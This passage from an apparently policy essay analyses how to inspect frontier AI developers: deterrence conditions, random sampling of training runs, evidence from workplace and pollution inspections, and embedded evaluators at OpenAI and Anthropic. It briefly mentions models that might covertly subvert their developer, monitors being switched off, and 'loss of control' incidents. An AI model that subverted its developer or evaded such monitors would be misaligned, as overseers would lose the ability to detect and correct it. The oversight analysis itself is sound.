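The weakest term is often d, because inspectors can easily prove that an evaluation is missing but not that it was half-hearted. The developer can show that it ran the tests and found nothing. If inspectors recognise poor elicitation only 10% of the time, the penalty in the first example has to rise from $25 million to $200 million. Vague duties also weaken the incentive, because inspectors may penalise developers that complied. If this happens with probability f, compliance no longer avoids the whole penalty, and the condition becomes q × (d − f) × F > c. If a rule is so unclear that inspectors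 penalise good and bad work equally often, even a very large fine gives developers no reason to do good work.

Developers have other reasons to comply, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits usually follow known incidents, so they do little to deter a developer from skipping an evaluation when skipping it will probably have no visible consequences.

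### Why some inspections should be random

Suppose an inspector can examine 20 of a developer's 200 routine runs and has a good risk score for ranking them. The 20 highest-scoring runs account for 60% of the expected dangerous ones, so inspecting exactly those 20 seems the obvious choice.

The developer supplied most of the data behind the score, though, so it can probably work out which runs the inspector will choose. It would then know that the other 180 won't be inspected, and no penalty could deter it from skipping the work on them. If a proper evaluation costs $100,000 a run, skipping all 180 would save the developer $18 million.

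Now suppose the inspector draws 15 runs by lot from the top 20 and five from the other 180. With a penalty of $5 million for each omission and a detection rate of 80%, a developer that skipped the work on all 180 would expect to pay

5 × 0.80 × $5 million = $20 million.

With five random inspections, the expected penalty is more than the developer would save by skipping the work, so the developer does it. With four, the expected penalty would be $16 million, and skipping the work would again be cheaper.

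Random inspections can have a large effect on safety. In the earlier forecasting example, the 180 lower-scoring runs contain 0.08 expected dangerous runs. If the developer's own evaluations catch 60% of those, the five random inspections prevent 0.048 dangerous runs from going unnoticed. In exchange, five of the top 20 runs go uninspected. Each has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous and a 0.24% chance of being dangerous and missed by the developer's evaluation. If an inspection would have caught half of those missed cases, leaving the five runs uninspected lets 0.006 more dangerous runs go unnoticed. The random inspections therefore prevent eight times as many missed dangerous runs as they allow, although they will almost never find a dangerous run themselves.

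The numbers are invented, but the argument depends on only two conditions. The inspector has to wait until after the work was due to announce which runs it chose, or the developer will do the work only on those runs. The inspector also needs a complete list of runs to choose from, which is another reason to compare the list with computing records.

### Evidence from workplaces and factories

Economists have measured the effects of inspections in other fields, but no comparable study of AI inspections exists. California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign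 that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

This is good evidence that inspections improve the places inspectors visit, but it provides little evidence about deterrence. Both groups of workplaces faced the same risk of a visit beforehand, so comparing them would not show whether the threat of inspection had made both safer.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel later asked whether the federal regulator, OSHA, could choose its targets better. OSHA listed workplaces with high past injury rates and, because it could not visit them all, assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by sending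 its inspectors there. Sending them to the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

The gain from better targeting is an estimate, since OSHA never tried the new rule. The estimate was possible only because OSHA had assigned some inspections at random. If it had always inspected the workplaces that looked worst, nobody could have separated the effect of an inspection from the reasons for choosing that workplace.

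The strongest evidence against random inspection comes from an experiment on 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) ran with the state's pollution regulator. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Plants in that group complied only slightly more often. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, and the regulator mostly reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters.

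Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to these results and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. But it had poor information about pollution, and according to the model, better monitoring would probably have reduced emissions further.

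These results are consistent with the deterrence condition. More inspections raised q in Gujarat, but F was close to zero for an ordinary violator, so qF barely changed. Random inspections are worth having only if the regulator will penalise what they typically find, which in AI will usually be a missing test or an unmonitored run rather than a catastrophe.

### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

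The field studies support directing most inspections at the runs that look riskiest and choosing the rest at random. They do not show what the split should be, and their numbers are a poor guide to AI because the settings they studied differ from it in several ways.

Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a regulator can visit all of them rather than a random sample. Within each company, it can randomly choose which runs to examine, which checkpoints to re-test and which claims in a safety case to trace back to the original records. The largest runs should all be examined, because there are few of them and missing one could have serious consequences.

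OSHA also had years of injury data to learn from, whereas dangerous capabilities are rare enough that an inspector of AI training may never find one in a routine run. Inspectors can learn more by looking for lapses in procedure, such as a switched-off monitor or a grader that could see the model's reasoning. If 5% of routine runs had such a lapse, 20 random inspections would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 50 would have a 92% chance. These faults are often in shared software, so finding one can lead to repairs across every run that uses it, whereas repairing a ladder makes only one workplace safer.

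The size of the effect carries over least well to AI. Inspectors who knew what a dangerous machine looked like reduced injuries by 9%. Inspectors of AI models have no equally reliable signs to look for, so a clean report from them would justify much less confidence.

### Annual audits and compulsory testing

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers. An audit can cover a year's records in one visit, which makes it a good time to draw a random sample of runs, including those that never led to a release. But annual audits are slow to catch problems. If a lapse is equally likely at any time of year, the next audit is on average six months away. By the time auditors find the problem, a developer that produces a new frontier model every 120 days will have started on the second model after the one affected. Audits are therefore better at deterring careless work than at stopping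 a particular dangerous model.

Some proposals would make testing before release compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, made testing and auditing one of five principles for legislation. According to Asianet Newsable, a government or a third party could do the testing, and the authorities could block a release or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

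The framework Anthropic published in June is more detailed and includes licensing the testers as an option. It would require each covered developer to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's main claims about risk. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential details.

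Two features affect whether the deterrence condition is met. Penalties would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, so a large developer could not treat them as a minor expense. An agency could also act if the evaluator had too little time or access to evaluate properly. A developer would then gain little by withholding information from the evaluator, because the resulting poor evaluation would itself count as a violation.

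The framework is less definite about blocking models. One option would let the agency act only on a short list of violations and not on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the agency could not block a dangerous model if neither the developer's nor the evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers. He argues that a law requiring this would change little unless it also made the tests hard to game and attached consequences to the results, and he wants Anthropic to explain how to do that. The penalties and access rule in Anthropic's June framework partly address this, but neither would require evaluators to look beyond the most capable models.

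### A share of each run's compute

Another proposal would assign government or international inspectors to every training run above a compute threshold. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training and receive a fixed fraction of the run's compute to do it. They could pause the run if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. Inspectors would preferably have experience with frontier AI, but they could have no past or present conflict of interest with the company, which would rule out many of the people who know its systems best.

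Giving inspectors a fixed fraction of each run's compute makes inspection grow automatically with the runs. If they got 1% of the compute of the example run used throughout, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would have 6 × 10²² FLOP. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is enough to generate about 300 billion tokens, or nearly 17 times the maximum needed for the UK institute's full set of 71 cyber tasks at five attempts each. Computing power would no longer limit the inspectors, but they would still be short of people who could design the tests and interpret the results.

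A fixed fraction of training compute works badly for small runs. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1% of that is enough for only 30 million tokens, which is less than the 50-million-token cap on a single attempt in the cyber tests. The fine-tuned model may be as capable as the original, or more so, but its inspectors would get one ten-thousandth as much compute as the original's.

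The proposal offers a partial answer because it counts the compute of the base model, and of any models that generated training data, towards its size threshold. If the inspectors' share were based on the same total, the fine-tune would get at least 6 × 10²² FLOP for inspection, a hundred times what the fine-tuning itself used. That would be infeasible for hundreds of routine runs. It would make more sense to pool the inspectors' compute across a developer's runs and let the inspectors allocate it, though they would still have to choose which runs to prioritize.

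### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can see things that no test of a finished model would reveal. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

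Earlier arrangements gave the developer much more control. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

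OpenAI announced its pilot of embedded assessors on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A second assessment, of the monitors, still to be agreed |
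| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The assessors' access depends on their task. OpenAI says it can include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with its researchers. That is far more than outside testers usually get. For example, METR can sample checkpoints and monitoring records from the run it is studying.

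OpenAI and each assessor agree on the subject in advance. METR can then set its own priorities, but only within the chosen run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo has to keep to agreed claims, models and periods. The four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These are important questions, and the third in particular needs inside access. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be an inspector's main task.

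The assessors also have much less access than an employee. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors may therefore never hear from an employee who knows that a test was rushed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

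OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's reports, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms give readers some warning of what is missing, but readers still cannot assess the withheld evidence.

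Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. All three see the pilot as a retreat from that promise. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

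Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what both companies promised. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and can request the removal only of narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

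METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has a middle tier, whose members get less information but can publish without permission, and a lower tier for narrow reviews, whose members need its approval to publish. Even the top tier has limited capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is right that they cannot read everything, but they could choose some of the documents at random, and finding no problems in that sample would give some evidence about the documents they had not read.

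### Cost, secrecy, competition and independence

Outside inspection takes up the developer's staff time as well as the inspector's. Setting up safeguards for sensitive access requires experienced staff, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may have few to spare. They suggest standard protocols, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and a single liaison to handle the evaluators' requests. Sampling also reduces the work, since a developer has to support 20 inspections instead of 200. The remaining burden is hardest to reduce for a flagship model, where a few weeks' delay can cost the developer more than the whole inspection.

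Developers have better reason to worry about secrecy. Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model gives to each token may be able to work out parts of its architecture, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Some would also handle versions of a model without its safeguards, and a leaked version could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of everything an inspector opens. An evaluator can also study some of a model's internals through a controlled interface without holding a copy of its parameters. These measures slow inspection, but they weaken the case for refusing it. Much of what a random inspection needs, such as proof that a monitor was running, reveals little about how to build a model.

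Another complaint is that the leading companies would write rules that suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and observes that Amodei called for a slower pace while his own company was winning the race. Defenders usually reply that the duties would apply only to very large developers, and the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's proposal do exclude most small companies. Amodei also accepts that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. These points don't fully answer Karpf, because a company that already has an inspection system can press for a law that resembles it, and a newly covered competitor would then have to build a similar system quickly. A regulator could reduce this advantage by writing the standards itself and charging developers for inspection in proportion to their training compute.

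Evaluators may also be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them or controls their access. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's case is similar, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company could withdraw either after a harsh report.

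Anthropic's June framework proposes to limit evaluators' conflicts of interest through pooled funding, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before an evaluator can take a job with a developer. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

A separate two-year experiment in Gujarat supports this idea. Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how factories obtained their compulsory pollution audits. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories in the trial, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other inspectors would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to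 report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The trial changed all these conditions together, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree in good faith, as they did over GPT-6.2 Astra. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and Anthropic says a mature one does not yet exist.
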